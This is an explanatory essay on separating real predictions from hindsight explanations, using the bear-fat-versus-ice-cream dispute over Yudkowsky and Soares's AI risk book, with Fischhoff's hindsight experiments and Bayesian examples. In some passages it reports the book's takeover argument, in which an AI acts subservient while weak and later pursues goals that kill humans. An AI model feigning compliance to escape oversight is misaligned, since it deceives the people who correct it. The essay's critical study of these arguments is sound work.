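# Telling a real prediction from an after-the-fact explanation in arguments about aliens and future AI

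## Would aliens have predicted ice cream?

Nobody has an alien or a superhuman AI to examine, so people who argue about what one would want reason from its origins. They describe the process that produced the creature and what that process favoured, then infer how the creature would behave. Biologists reason this way about animals too, but they can check their conclusions by observing the animal. Nobody can do that yet with aliens or future AI, and it is easy to construct a plausible explanation once you know the outcome. Part of the problem is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how foreseeable it was. So even a persuasive account of how a creature came to want something may not show that its author could have predicted the want without already knowing about it.

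A dispute about ice cream, small as it is, contains most of the difficulty.

### The aliens' guess

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods will kill everybody. In chapter 4, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, they imagine aliens who have studied human evolution closely and try to predict what humans will enjoy eating. The aliens know that humans evolved a taste for fat and sugar, which supply energy the body can use, and a craving for salt. So they predict raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but humans actually went for ice cream.

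Bear fat with honey and salt is a reasonable guess, because it fits the description "fatty, sweet and salty" at least as well as ice cream does. The aliens correctly understand how evolution trained humans, but they still fail to predict ice cream.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not lay out their premises in a list, so any list is a reconstruction. Going by the passages their critics quote and by the book's online supplement, the argument runs roughly like this:

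1. A training process favours behaviour that gets certain results in certain surroundings. It does not thereby give the creature a desire for those results. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, yet humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, a page of the supplement, are not simply machines for having as many children as possible.
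2. What the process leaves behind is a set of inner drives that led to the favoured results in those surroundings. Many different sets of drives would have done equally well there.
3. When the creature gains new abilities, it can satisfy its drives in ways its ancestors could not, and the drives and the favoured results come apart. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, gives the book's examples as ice cream, the calorie-free sweetener sucralose, and sex with contraception.
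4. An observer who knew only the training could not have said beforehand which new satisfactions the creature would pick.
5. Developers make AI systems by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a network again and again so that its output scores better. In the respect that matters, this resembles natural selection.

The conclusion is that people cannot predict what an AI will want once it is powerful enough to choose, even if they know how developers trained it. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The second claim does not follow from the first. It also requires that very few of the possible preferences would be good for humans, and the aliens' failure to predict the menu is not evidence for or against that.

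Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, dispute the analogy between evolution and AI training in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that natural selection can only alter the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is the closer parallel. We can predict quite reliably, for example, that someone raised in a culture that regards lending at interest as immoral will think so too. If the three are right, AI developers could predict AI fairly well even if aliens could not have predicted ice cream. Hanson objects that the argument from evolution would apply to any descendants who change through selection or training, including human ones, and he takes this to mean that it proves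 too much.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the ice cream example to illustrate their claim that knowledge of the training was not enough to predict what humans would want. If aliens could have predicted ice cream with moderate effort, the claim would lose the illustration that makes it feel obvious. It could still be true, since humans want plenty of other odd things.

### A jar of bear fat

The blogger behind Signore Galilei noticed that nobody had checked the passage's assumption that the aliens' dish would be unpleasant. It might be delicious and only impractical. In *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (November 2025), the blogger describes buying a jar of bear fat and serving it with honey and salt flakes to people at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. The aliens had specified raw fat, but the blogger used rendered fat (melted down and strained) to avoid parasites.

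About ten people came, and six filled in a survey rating the snack and ice cream out of ten. Their scores, with bear fat first, were 10 and 10, 9 and 10, 10 and 7, 7 and 9, 8 and 6, and 7 and 9. Two people preferred the bear fat, three preferred ice cream, and one rated them equally. Both foods averaged 8.5. The blogger gave the bear fat a 6 or 7 and said it would make a better appetizer than dessert.

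The tie is weak evidence, as the blogger acknowledged when giving the full results. The six had chosen to come and try bear fat, had stayed long enough to fill in a form, and may have liked the novelty. They were comparing bear fat they had just tasted, with good local honey and fancy salt, to whatever ice cream they happened to remember. An hour or so later, the blogger ate a mass-produced ice cream sandwich and thought it perhaps worse than the bear fat, though ice cream from a local shop was much better. The results show only that some people enjoy a cooked variant of the aliens' dish in small amounts, often on a cracker.

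Yudkowsky replied that the treat is not popular in supermarkets. He guessed that some of his admirers either were so set on proving him wrong that they declared it better than ice cream, or had never cared much for ice cream. The blogger was then asked in a follow-up comment why nobody was betting on the treat as a product if a third of the people who try it prefer it to ice cream. The blogger answered that bears are wild animals and that a steady supply of autumn bear fat would be too hard to get, even for a food truck.

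The original post had already granted that ice cream is what people mass-produce, and a reader, Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, thought the aliens were mistaken only about that. On his reading, it was perfectly sensible for them to think humans would like the food they predicted, but wrong to expect it to become a major treat. The aliens might be predicting what tastes good or what shops will widely sell, and they could be right about one and wrong about the other.

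### "So put in the work"

In the most important exchange, another reader asked whether ice cream had really been so hard to predict. This reader argued that people mass-produce food that is easy to mass-produce, which favors cream from domesticated plant-eaters, and plant sugar over honey. Five minutes of effort, on this view, would have ruled out bear fat. The reader added that a meal of pure rendered fat makes people feel sick, while the stomach can handle cream by the bowl because its fat is already dispersed in water. Disgust at raw wild meat is also sensible, the reader argued, because it carries parasites, and people do eat raw fish, and in Germany raw pork, once they trust where it came from. The reader even explained why people leave salt out of ice cream, and someone else then pointed out that fancy makers put it in. The reader conceded that getting from plant sugar and cream to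 ice cream in particular was a bit harder, but concluded that people should put in the work rather than call it unpredictable.

Another commenter noted that each step from plants to plant-eaters to meat-eaters loses about a factor of ten in efficiency, and that milking an animal is a more efficient way to get calories than killing it. Aliens with a general grasp of biology could work that out in advance. But domestication only rules out bears as the source of the fat. Lard with honey and salt would be easy to mass-produce, as a further commenter observed, yet ice cream is more popular than that too. The explanation therefore depends mostly on digestion, and the evidence in the thread is mixed. One person had a bad experience with pure fat, while another reported often drinking 150 ml of olive oil, with some nausea if gulped and no trouble if sipped over 45 minutes.

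One reader saw some post-hoc reasoning in the method, since it is easy to rationalise a liking for ice cream after the fact and much harder to make such precise new predictions. The same reader asked how much the aliens are supposed to know. To predict chocolate ice cream, they would need to know the chemistry of the biosphere, how mammals feed their young, and enough about insect and human nervous systems to guess that plants might make something like caffeine and that humans might enjoy it. Without that knowledge, the reader said, the aliens would be stuck with guesses like gasoline.

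In the other reply, someone challenged the confident reader to make an equivalent prediction about a random feature of the evolved world, other than the bear fat case, that the reader did not already know about. The challenger said the reasoning sounded plausible but is a lot easier when you already know the evidence.

The reader answered that this is the right question to consider first, but not quite the right one to answer. To "predict" ice cream, the reader would have to pretend not to know certain things, and someone would have to decide which. Aliens who had travelled here and seen what humans did with wolves would surely know about domestication. The reader admitted coming up with the digestion explanation only after swallowing a lot of pure oil. But explanations are often easier to check than to come up with, and an alien who cared about being right would abduct a few people and run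 the experiment. The reader also doubted that anyone needs such long-range foresight. A driver in fog needs to see the road bend in time, but doesn't need to know what rocks lie at the bottom of a distant cliff. Thousands of years passed between the first livestock and widespread ice cream, which left plenty of time to notice where things were heading.

This reply is serious, but it doesn't meet the challenge. The reader did offer other predictions, such as how a whole bowl of bear fat would feel to someone who had never eaten any, but these concern the reader's own body and habits, not an unfamiliar species. The objection about pretended ignorance is still sound, because a forecast means little until someone has said what the forecaster may know. The reader also in effect concedes that the good explanations came from present costs, present stomachs and present experiments, not from reasoning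 forward from the ancestral environment. That is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares say about knowing only the training. The remaining disagreement is over whether one can always examine the creature itself in time, which matters much more for AI than for ice cream.

A second, similar argument, under a January 2026 republication of Hanson's essay, went a little further because one side proposed a general rule. Falk Lieder argued that all three of the book's food and sex examples were predictable. He reasoned that a creature with limited resources will have detectors for useful subgoals, such as finding energy. These detectors will check only a few features, with limited precision, so they will also respond to things that share those features but were absent from the creature's past. Erich Grunewald replied that this seemed to work for ice cream and contraception, but asked how it would apply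 to peacocks' tails, or to poetry, chess, monasticism and philosophy. He thought such a rule might tell us that misfires are very likely without telling us which ones to expect. Lieder's rule still improves on the ice cream explanations, because someone could test it on a species they had never studied.

### Hindsight on both sides

The suspicion that has so far fallen on people who say ice cream was predictable applies just as much to people who say it was not. Yudkowsky and Soares knew what humans eat when they chose a food that would surprise an alien. If they had wanted to show how much evolution reveals, they could have chosen a food that aliens would get right. For example, one reader in the discussion suggested dropping the odder parts of the aliens' guess (that the food would come from a bear, be raw and contain no protein), which leaves something like maple-glazed bacon, a food that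 shops sell in large quantities. A single example chosen for its outcome cannot show how often aliens would succeed.

The wrong guess has the same defect, because people who already knew the answer wrote it for the aliens and intended it to miss. Knowing the outcome distorts people's sense of what a clever outsider would say. Aliens who didn't know the answer might have made a better guess than bear fat, or a much worse one.

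### Four different things people were doing

An *advance prediction* is a statement of what someone will find, fixed before the person making it knows the result. The aliens make one, but only within the story. Two real commenters made more modest predictions that could turn out wrong. One expected ice cream to win a blind taste test. The other proposed setting up two free stalls in public, ideally outside San Francisco so that fewer people would be in on the joke, and invited anyone who thought the bear fat would draw the longer queue to bet on it. The blogger also drafted the first part of the post before tasting anything, but claimed only that the dish might be good, and had the subtitle "So you don't have to" ready in case it wasn't.

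*Retrodiction* means deriving an already known fact from a theory. Lieder's argument is a retrodiction. He starts from what any creature with detectors that need few resources should be like and derives a liking for sweet, fatty novelties, which everyone already knew about. The theory does not mention food, which counts somewhat in its favor. An earlier essay against Yudkowsky, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, claims it is "straightforward to explain" why humans came to like ice cream. One respondent agreed that the explanation made sense and said Yudkowsky would give basically the same one, with one exception. The two sides can therefore agree on most of a retrodiction and still disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the result.

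*Accommodation* is building or adjusting a theory to fit a fact already known. Yudkowsky did this openly before the book came out. He used to say that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. A reader objected that ice cream is typically about 20% sugar and 10% fat, while an equal mixture of honey and animal fat, both available to our ancestors, is 41% sugar and 50% fat. Yudkowsky answered "Point conceded" but said that the analogy still held and was if anything more meaningful, since the appeal of ice cream now depended on details such as its being cold, which nothing obvious about the ancestral environment would suggest. The revised version may well be true, and he deserves credit for correcting an error in public. But he revised it to fit known facts about ice cream, so those facts cannot also count as successful predictions. Since he thought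 the correction, if anything, strengthened the analogy, it is also fair to ask what correction would have weakened it.

*Post-hoc rationalisation* is an explanation that someone makes after learning the outcome and would have made as readily for a different one. An example comes from the bear fat discussion. A reader mentioned that their father-in-law had enjoyed a sandwich of lard, honey and chestnuts on holiday in the Alps, and immediately explained that this made sense because the ingredients are local and traditional, and people in the cold burn more energy and so favour denser food. That may be right, but explaining why people eat honeyed lard took no more effort than explaining why they don't, and a theory of food that explains both equally well gives no reason to expect either. Barnett and colleagues make the same criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of AI, which they say "only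 ever explains data after the fact". They leave open whether the two reinterpret their old claims to fit new evidence, which would be accommodation, or whether the claims were always vague enough to fit anything.

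## Write the claim so that it could fail

Before anyone can judge whether aliens would have predicted ice cream, someone has to write down what would count as a correct prediction. The people arguing about bear fat rarely did this, and some of them were arguing about different predictions.

### Enjoying it, selling it, choosing it freely

One reader of the bear fat post noticed that the aliens could be right that humans would enjoy bear fat with honey and salt but wrong that shops would sell a lot of it. The aliens could also mean that humans would choose it over other foods if cost, supply and technology set no limits. These are the enjoyment claim, the market claim and the free-choice claim.

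The tasting in *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* tests only the claim about enjoyment. It is weak evidence about what shops would sell, and weaker evidence about what humans would eat if they could have anything.

The market claim is a poor substitute for the other two, because many things besides taste decide what sells. When someone proposed selling jars of beef tallow with honey and salt, another participant answered that 90% of packaged-food startups fail within their first year. If the tallow company failed too, you would learn almost nothing about whether people like honeyed tallow. Comparing the queues at two free stalls, as was also proposed, has a similar problem. One commenter objected that a queue shows which food people expect to like from its appearance, and perhaps which they think is good for their status. Another suggested making everybody try a little of each before choosing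 a full helping. With that change, the enjoyment claim becomes a prediction that could turn out false: at least half of the people who have tasted both will choose the bear fat.

One comment on the post, perhaps the sharpest, raised the free-choice claim. Suppose humans prefer bear fat and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm. Then as humans grow richer and more capable, they should switch to bear fat, just as the aliens said. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a creature's preferences should look stranger, not more predictable, once it can get what it really wants. The blogger partly defends Yudkowsky by saying that ice cream is still what we mass-produce, but this doesn't help him much, because if practical constraints explain the sales of ice cream, the example counts against his argument.

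The same commenter thought the book's argument still holds, because neither food is probably the best humans could come up with. People who could engineer any food and alter their own taste buds would probably choose something much weirder, and might give up physical food for simulated eating. Even people who like natural food might want meat from animals rapidly evolved for flavour. Another participant doubted that many lovers of natural food would accept that. Neither could cite evidence, because nobody has ever eaten without constraints.

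For a powerful AI, the free-choice claim matters most. Developers can watch what a system does when it has a few options and people are supervising it, which is roughly like watching someone eat a cracker. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a later stage. In a passage Hanson quotes, they distinguish between what an AI is trained to do, the preferences it develops, and how it fulfils those preferences "once it has more power and ability".

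We can still test a free-choice claim by asking what happens as constraints loosen. One reader of the bear fat post noted that mucky fat, the meat dripping that people in the north of England spread on bread, seems to have become less popular as food has got cheaper. This is one casual observation about one food, but it is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what people stop eating when they can afford other food.

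### How much detail to demand

Predictions also differ in how much they specify. "Something fatty and sweet" is a loose prediction about food, "a sweetened dairy food" is narrower, and "frozen sweetened cream" is narrower still. Frozen sweetened cream is always fatty and sweet, so the detailed prediction can't be more probable than the loose one. But it is more impressive when it comes true, as long as the theory gave some reason to expect the detail.

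Whether the aliens in the book succeeded depends on how specific their prediction had to be. Someone in the discussion pointed out that bear fat with sugar and salt is qualitatively quite similar to ice cream. The aliens were right if they had to name a rich food that is fatty, sweet and a little salty, and wrong only if they had to name the particular treat. One commenter added that people also drink milkshakes and eat gelato, frozen yogurt and soft serve, so popular treats form a fairly continuous range. Before hearing the guess, somebody has to decide whether an answer like "a cold drink of sweetened milk" would count as predicting ice cream.

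The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that the exact winner would be hard to name in advance, but asked whether accidents of history and culture might be part of the reason. If ice cream beat similar desserts partly by luck, then the aliens' trouble predicting the last few details has little to do with a gap between what evolution favoured and what humans want. Even someone who understood human desires perfectly would find it hard to predict which of several similar desserts would become most popular.

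People need to know whether an AI will leave them alive and free, which seems like a much coarser question than what its equivalent of a favourite flavour would be. The same commenter disagreed. They thought we could probably guess that an advanced AI would want to harness the energy of a star, just as we could guess that humans would enjoy fat with honey and salt. But they thought guessing that the AI would want humans to be satisfied was more like guessing which treat would become popular.

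Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with an example that Hanson also quotes. They think most alien species would not choose a civilisation in which every home contained a large prime number of stones. A species that cared about stones would find the question "is the number right?" simple and important, but to everyone else it would pick out a tiny, arbitrary set of homes. They believe that "a future full of happy, free people" would look equally arbitrary to most powerful AIs. If so, a question that seems coarse to humans requires a very detailed prediction. But if training on human language and approval makes human welfare easy for an AI to care about, the question is as coarse as it looks. The ice cream example doesn't settle which is true, because nobody trained humans to care about what aliens care about.

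### Tests that a false claim would fail

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the standard account of what makes a claim testable. A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would contradict it. Popper complained that Alfred Adler's psychoanalysis could explain any behaviour, and he thought this was only because it ruled nothing out. He preferred theories that make risky predictions. By this standard, "humans will like some of the foods they invent" is worthless, while "humans will like fatty, sweet food" is at least a start.

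A failed prediction rarely disproves a claim by itself, because every test relies on further assumptions. If a brick fell upwards, a physicist would look for a hidden string before giving up on gravity. Similarly, if everyone at the bear fat tasting had hated the snack, a defender of the aliens could have blamed the result on the fat being rendered rather than raw, and might have been right. To prevent such excuses, the person making the claim should say beforehand which conditions the test has to meet, and then accept the result if the test meets them.

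Claims about what a creature would want are also hard to test because they are usually claims about what is probable, and no single observation contradicts "probably". Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, addresses this problem with a standard she calls severe testing. A good result supports a claim only if the claim would probably have done worse on that test had it been false. Even if most people would dislike bear fat with honey, volunteers who had turned up specially to eat it might well have rated it favorably, so the tasting was not a severe test of what people in general enjoy. A tasting among strangers who didn't know what was on the cracker would be more severe.

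### Putting numbers on it

The likelihood ratio measures how much a successful prediction should count. It is the probability of the result if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. You multiply your earlier odds on the theory by this ratio to get your new odds.

To write a claim that could fail, you need a rival theory. Suppose the theory is that humans evolved to crave the nutrients their ancestors needed, and the rival is that people mostly like whatever they grew up eating. If you start out thinking the rival is four times as likely, the odds on the theory are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

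If the theory is true, you would be 90% sure that humans like fatty, sweet, salty food. If the rival is true, you would still be 60% sure, since a lot of the food people grow up with is like that. The ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. The aliens' correct prediction therefore raises the theory's odds only from 1:4 to 1.5:4, or from a probability of 20% to about 27%.

The prediction that frozen sweetened cream is a top-selling treat is unlikely to come true even if the theory is right, so we might assign it a probability of 5% under the theory and 0.5% under the rival. The ratio is 10, so if the prediction comes true, odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, and the probability of the theory rises to about 71%. The same arithmetic works for failed predictions, using the probabilities of failure.

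| Prediction | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if the rival is true | Theory's probability after a success | Theory's probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans like fatty, sweet, salty food | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Frozen sweetened cream is a top-selling treat | 5% | 0.5% | 71% | 19% |

If humans turned out not to like fatty, sweet, salty food, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But if aliens predicted frozen sweetened cream and were wrong, the probability of their theory would fall only from 20% to 19%, because everyone expected that prediction to fail. The aliens in the book made a similarly unlikely guess, bear fat, so their mistake is very weak evidence against their understanding of human taste.

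Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this. They said only that the biology was not enough to pick out the food, not that the aliens had it wrong, and a 5% chance of success more or less supports that. Still, 5% is ten times 0.5%. You can learn a lot from a theory about which outcomes to take seriously, even if you can't use it to name the right one.

These ratios are easy to misuse. Detail that has nothing to do with the theory doesn't raise the ratio. If the aliens add that the shops will sell the cream in round tubs, and that has an even chance under both the theory and its rival, both probabilities halve and the ratio is still 10. The aliens also can't count 1.5 for predicting fatty, sweet, salty food and then another 10 for predicting frozen cream, because most of what makes the loose prediction true is already part of the detailed one. And someone has to set the rival and all the probabilities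 before the result is known, which is partly why Mayo distrusts likelihood ratios. Once people know the data, they can always invent a rival that fits perfectly, or raise the theory's 5% to make the theory look better.

### Testing "nobody could have predicted it"

Saying that nobody could have predicted something is a claim about everyone else's abilities, and it can be wrong, even though it sounds like a modest admission of ignorance.

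Suppose an examiner picks a hundred species that the guessers have never studied and asks which food each one likes best. Each question has twenty options that look equally plausible to somebody who knows nothing of the species' past. The guessers then learn how each species evolved, but not what it eats now. Random guessing would get about 5 right out of 100. If the guessers also get about 5, the history didn't help them, and the claim of unpredictability has passed a fair test. Random guessing produces 10 or more correct answers only about 3% of the time, so a score of 10 would count against the claim, and a score of 30 would refute its strict form.

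But a score of 30 also means 70 mistakes, so someone who had said only that such guesses usually fail would be right. The book's phrase, "practically impossible to predict", is closer to the strict form, and anyone who defends it should say what score would make them give it up.

Using many species makes the test much stronger than asking a hundred people to guess about ice cream would. People who have read the same biology tend to make the same guesses, so their hundred answers might amount to only a few independent ones. If their guesses were independent and each had a 5% chance of being right, the probability that at least one person would name the right food by luck would be over 99%. So one person's correct guess doesn't refute the claim of unpredictability, just as one invented alien's wrong guess doesn't support it.

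Adding more examples doesn't help if people choose them because they are surprising. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, in the web magazine AI Frontiers, mentions sucralose and the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch. Both illustrate well how odd the products of evolution can be. But to know how often people would guess wrong, you would also need to count the preferences that are too unsurprising to mention, such as thirsty animals wanting water.

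*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks why AI systems should develop bizarre preferences when virtually all organisms have "extremely normal preferences", and observes that humans like ice cream but not jet fuel. The reviewer is right that the oddities may be a small minority. But ice cream seems normal to us because we eat it, and almost any established habit of a species will look normal after the fact. A fairer count would draw preferences at random and see how many of them people could guess. Without such a count, a list of strange cases and a general impression that animals are sensible are about equally weak evidence.

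People who think such failures are predictable should also propose a test. In the thread under the republication of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argued from his rule about imprecise detectors that it should be possible to predict many of these failures from the data or simulated environments used to train an AI. Developers could then prevent them, or regulators could keep the systems away from situations likely to trigger them, much as governments ban highly addictive drugs. To test this claim, someone could use Lieder's rule to list the misfires expected from a training set, then check whether that list predicts the actual misfires better than one from a person who had never seen the data. Lieder did not offer a list, so his rule is promising but untested.

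### Knowing who wins without knowing the moves

An outcome can be predictable even when none of the steps leading to it are. Yudkowsky explained how in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay much older than the book. He did not know what moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make against a weaker grandmaster, and he was not good enough at chess to guess differently for the two players. His belief that Kasparov was better amounted to expecting the game to end in a position where Kasparov had won. An enormous number of positions fit that description, but a draw or a loss would contradict it, so it is a real prediction.

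His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. He can't say whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He can be confident without knowing where in the city they started, as long as he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the roads.

The prediction that Yudkowsky will reach the airport depends largely on his friend's wish to get him there. Yudkowsky makes the same point about chess, where we can predict how Kasparov's games will end because we know his goal. Surprising moves alone don't justify predicting that an opponent will win, since one who moves at random will also surprise you constantly and will probably lose.

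In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) argues that the same system can be unpredictable in one domain and completely predictable in another. A novice playing a powerful chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Anyone who claims that a system is unpredictable should therefore specify the domain.

The aliens are in nearly the opposite position to somebody watching Kasparov. The spectator knows the goal but can't guess the moves, whereas the aliens know a lot about how humans came to be and are trying to work out the goal. The chess comparison shows that a capable AI's results could be predictable if people knew what it wanted. It doesn't help them find that out, which Yudkowsky and Soares say cannot be done.

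They nevertheless make a confident prediction about the result, so they need some other reason for it. A *Book review* on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing describes their comparison with an ice cube in hot water. You can't trace every molecule, but you know the ice will melt. This argument differs from the one about Kasparov because the water has no goal. You can predict melting because nearly all the paths the molecules could take end in melted ice. The comparison carries over to AI only if nearly all the goals an AI might end up with would lead to human deaths. In Hanson's paraphrase, the book does claim that an AI would kill us to achieve most of the things it could want.

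So one can consistently say that an AI's preferences are unpredictable but its effect on humans is predictable. The prediction about its effect assumes, though, that few of the goals an AI might end up with leave room for people, and the ice cream story gives no evidence for that. The assumption would be false if a large share of the goals that training actually produces left room for people, or if training favoured such goals even though they were rare among all imaginable goals. Unlike heat, which does not steer the molecules in a glass of water towards ice, developers are at least trying to steer AI towards such goals.

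### Would it apply to our grandchildren?

Hanson objects that the book's argument, as he summarizes it, proves too much. If we can predict little about what a mind will want later from knowing what shaped it, the same is true of human descendants, who will also change through selection and culture. So he divides all future creatures that change in this way into a small "us" and a big "them". We can't predict what "they" will want, and they will be much more powerful than we are, so by the book's reasoning we should expect them to kill us and should prevent them from existing. Hanson thinks nobody should accept that conclusion, so something must be wrong with the reasoning.

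Hanson reports two replies from people who accept his summary. Some say that AI may change faster than other descendants would. He answers that culture can also change human values quite fast, and that he isn't sure why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures involved live through. Others say that human desires are less pliable than those of AIs, but he sees much less difference between the two than they do.

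A reader commenting on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a blog post about a conversation with Hanson, accepted part of the objection but was still worried about AI. The reader argued that people also have reason to be concerned about drifting values in their human descendants, since earlier humans would not endorse the result, but that AI makes the problem urgent because everything happens faster. This view is consistent, and speed is surely relevant if people need time to notice a change and correct it. But anyone who holds it can no longer claim that AI is a special case in principle.

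A commenter under Hanson's own essay gives the best reply. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but that doesn't mean every change to a car's design will ruin the engine. Random changes will, but engineers who know what they are doing can change the design and keep it working. In the same way, the commenter says, good things can last into the future if beings who value them set out to make other beings who value them too.

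This reply answers the objection as Hanson stated it. He had treated the argument as covering any change at all, and the commenter restricts it to changes that nobody competent is steering. Parents and teachers do steer, if imperfectly, so the argument no longer counts against our grandchildren. It no longer counts automatically against AI either, because developers are also trying to steer, and someone now has to show that they will do it badly.

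In the thread under the republished essay, a participant quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks AI development is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. Breeders controlled which dogs reproduced and selected ruthlessly against aggression, and most dogs are now meek and friendly. Boudry argues that designers, customers and regulators similarly select for friendly AI. Dogs do show that selection can produce roughly the temperament the selectors wanted. But they are also weaker than their owners in most of the ways that matter and live under close supervision, so their good behaviour tells us little about what they would do with a free choice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to behave differently once it has that choice. They say it may act subservient while it is "young and dumb" and later invent its own substitute for subservience, much as humans invented sucralose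 as a substitute for sugar.

People can reasonably argue about whether steering would hold up under those conditions, but ice cream is odd evidence to use in that argument. Evolution had no engineer who wanted humans to eat one thing rather than another, or who checked the design.

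## Check whether the answer shaped the explanation

Even when a claim could turn out to be false, the person making it may have started with the answer and built the reasoning to fit. To check, you need to know which facts the person was entitled to use and how easily the same reasoning would have led to a different answer.

### What the aliens may know

An *information set* is everything the predictor may know when making the prediction. The people arguing about ice cream never agreed on one. The reader who thought ice cream was predictable assumed the aliens knew about domestication, milk, digestion and parasites as well as human evolution. Sweetened cream looks like an easy guess given those facts.

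The reader had a good reason to be generous, since anyone who assumes that visiting aliens don't know about domestication has to explain why. Another commenter asked, "have you seen a bear, Mr. Alien?" and thought that even a modest understanding of Earth's biosphere would rule out bear fat.

The reply is that we pick out these facts because we know the answer. Aliens who had studied Earth would know an enormous number of things about humans, and nothing would show them which few lead to ice cream. For example, they would know that most mammals, including most humans, lose much of their ability to digest milk sugar after weaning. This is as much a fact about digestion as the reader's point about cream, and it suggests that adult humans won't want dairy food at all, but the reader's explanation leaves it out. If humans avoided dairy, people explaining why would probably mention this fact first.

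People also find it hard to tell what they have worked out from what they already knew. One commenter listed reasons why nobody domesticated bears: they are dangerous, hard to fence in and slow to breed, they don't live in herds with a hierarchy, and they can't tolerate crowding. The commenter honestly described this as "Guessing/remembering a few", but an alien would have had to guess all of the reasons.

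A cutoff date can meet both sides' concerns better than a list of permitted facts. The aliens would know everything they could have observed by that date, including whatever would mislead them. If the date falls before farming, they know about milk and parasites and can test how human stomachs cope with fat, but they have never seen a herd of cattle. If it falls shortly before the first ice cream, they have seen dairies and sugar, so the guess is much easier. The two sides may both be right if they are assuming different dates.

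The choice of date should depend on what the example is for. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the aliens stand for people who know how an AI was trained but have not yet seen it with great power. Developers can run experiments on the systems they have, so it seems fair to let the aliens abduct a few early humans and feed them fat. It would be less fair to let them watch humans who already have farms and kitchens, because the aliens are supposed to foresee the effects of those new abilities. One participant in the thread doubted that we know as much about a future superintelligence as the aliens would need to know about humans to predict chocolate ice cream. That seems right for now, so even if the aliens could make the prediction under fair conditions, this would not show that people could do the same for AI.

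People asked to predict from an earlier date still know what happened after it. A human playing the alien still knows about ice cream. Experimenters who test forecasting systems face a similar problem, called leakage, when the answer reaches a predictor that isn't supposed to have it. Psychologists have measured how much difference knowing the answer makes for humans.

### Four endings to one war

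The best-known experiments are in psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It said that the Gurkhas were brave but few, and that the British officers were used to fighting on plains and "learned caution only after sharp reverses". He chose a war obscure enough that the students wouldn't know how it ended.

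One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a sentence added at the end saying what had happened, and each group got a different ending, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, in the light of the passage. These are the averages for 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem, 20 in each group:

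| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but every ending looked more probable to the students who believed it had happened. The probabilities of the four endings can't add up to more than 100%, because only one ending could happen. The figures in the last column add up to about 171%, so the groups can't all have been right that their own ending was fairly predictable.

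Fischhoff ran this design six times with four events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all of them, students who were told an ending gave it a higher probability than uninformed students did, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points, with an average of 10.8. The increase was proportionally largest for endings that the uninformed students had thought unlikely. This is a reason to doubt that ice cream was obvious, because someone predicting in advance would be very unlikely to name a particular frozen dessert.

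The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage from 1 to 7. Among the Hebrew-speaking students, those told of a British victory gave an average rating of 5.78 to the fact that the officers learned caution after sharp reverses. Those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11, and those told no outcome rated it 4.28. This supports the suspicion about the aliens' information set, because knowing the outcome changed which facts people considered important, even though they all had the same facts. When Fischhoff asked how much they had relied on the passage, those who knew an ending also reported drawing more on outside knowledge.

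Some of the rise could come from learning. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four earlier wars exactly like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. On hearing that they won another, the judge should raise the estimate for such wars above 50%. Learning and hindsight bias can also occur together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* recounts a 2023 finding by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur that people who showed the bias after learning facts about a subject also made better estimates about new cases. So the reader who swallowed a lot of pure oil may understand fat better now, but that doesn't tell us what the reader would have predicted before swallowing it.

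In his second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students how each event ended and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known. They still gave the reported endings probabilities that were 9.2 points higher on average than those from the group that didn't know, which was not significantly less than the 10.8-point difference in the first experiment. The effect varied a good deal and almost vanished for the Gurkha war, where two of the four reported endings got slightly lower probabilities than in the uninformed group. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except chance.

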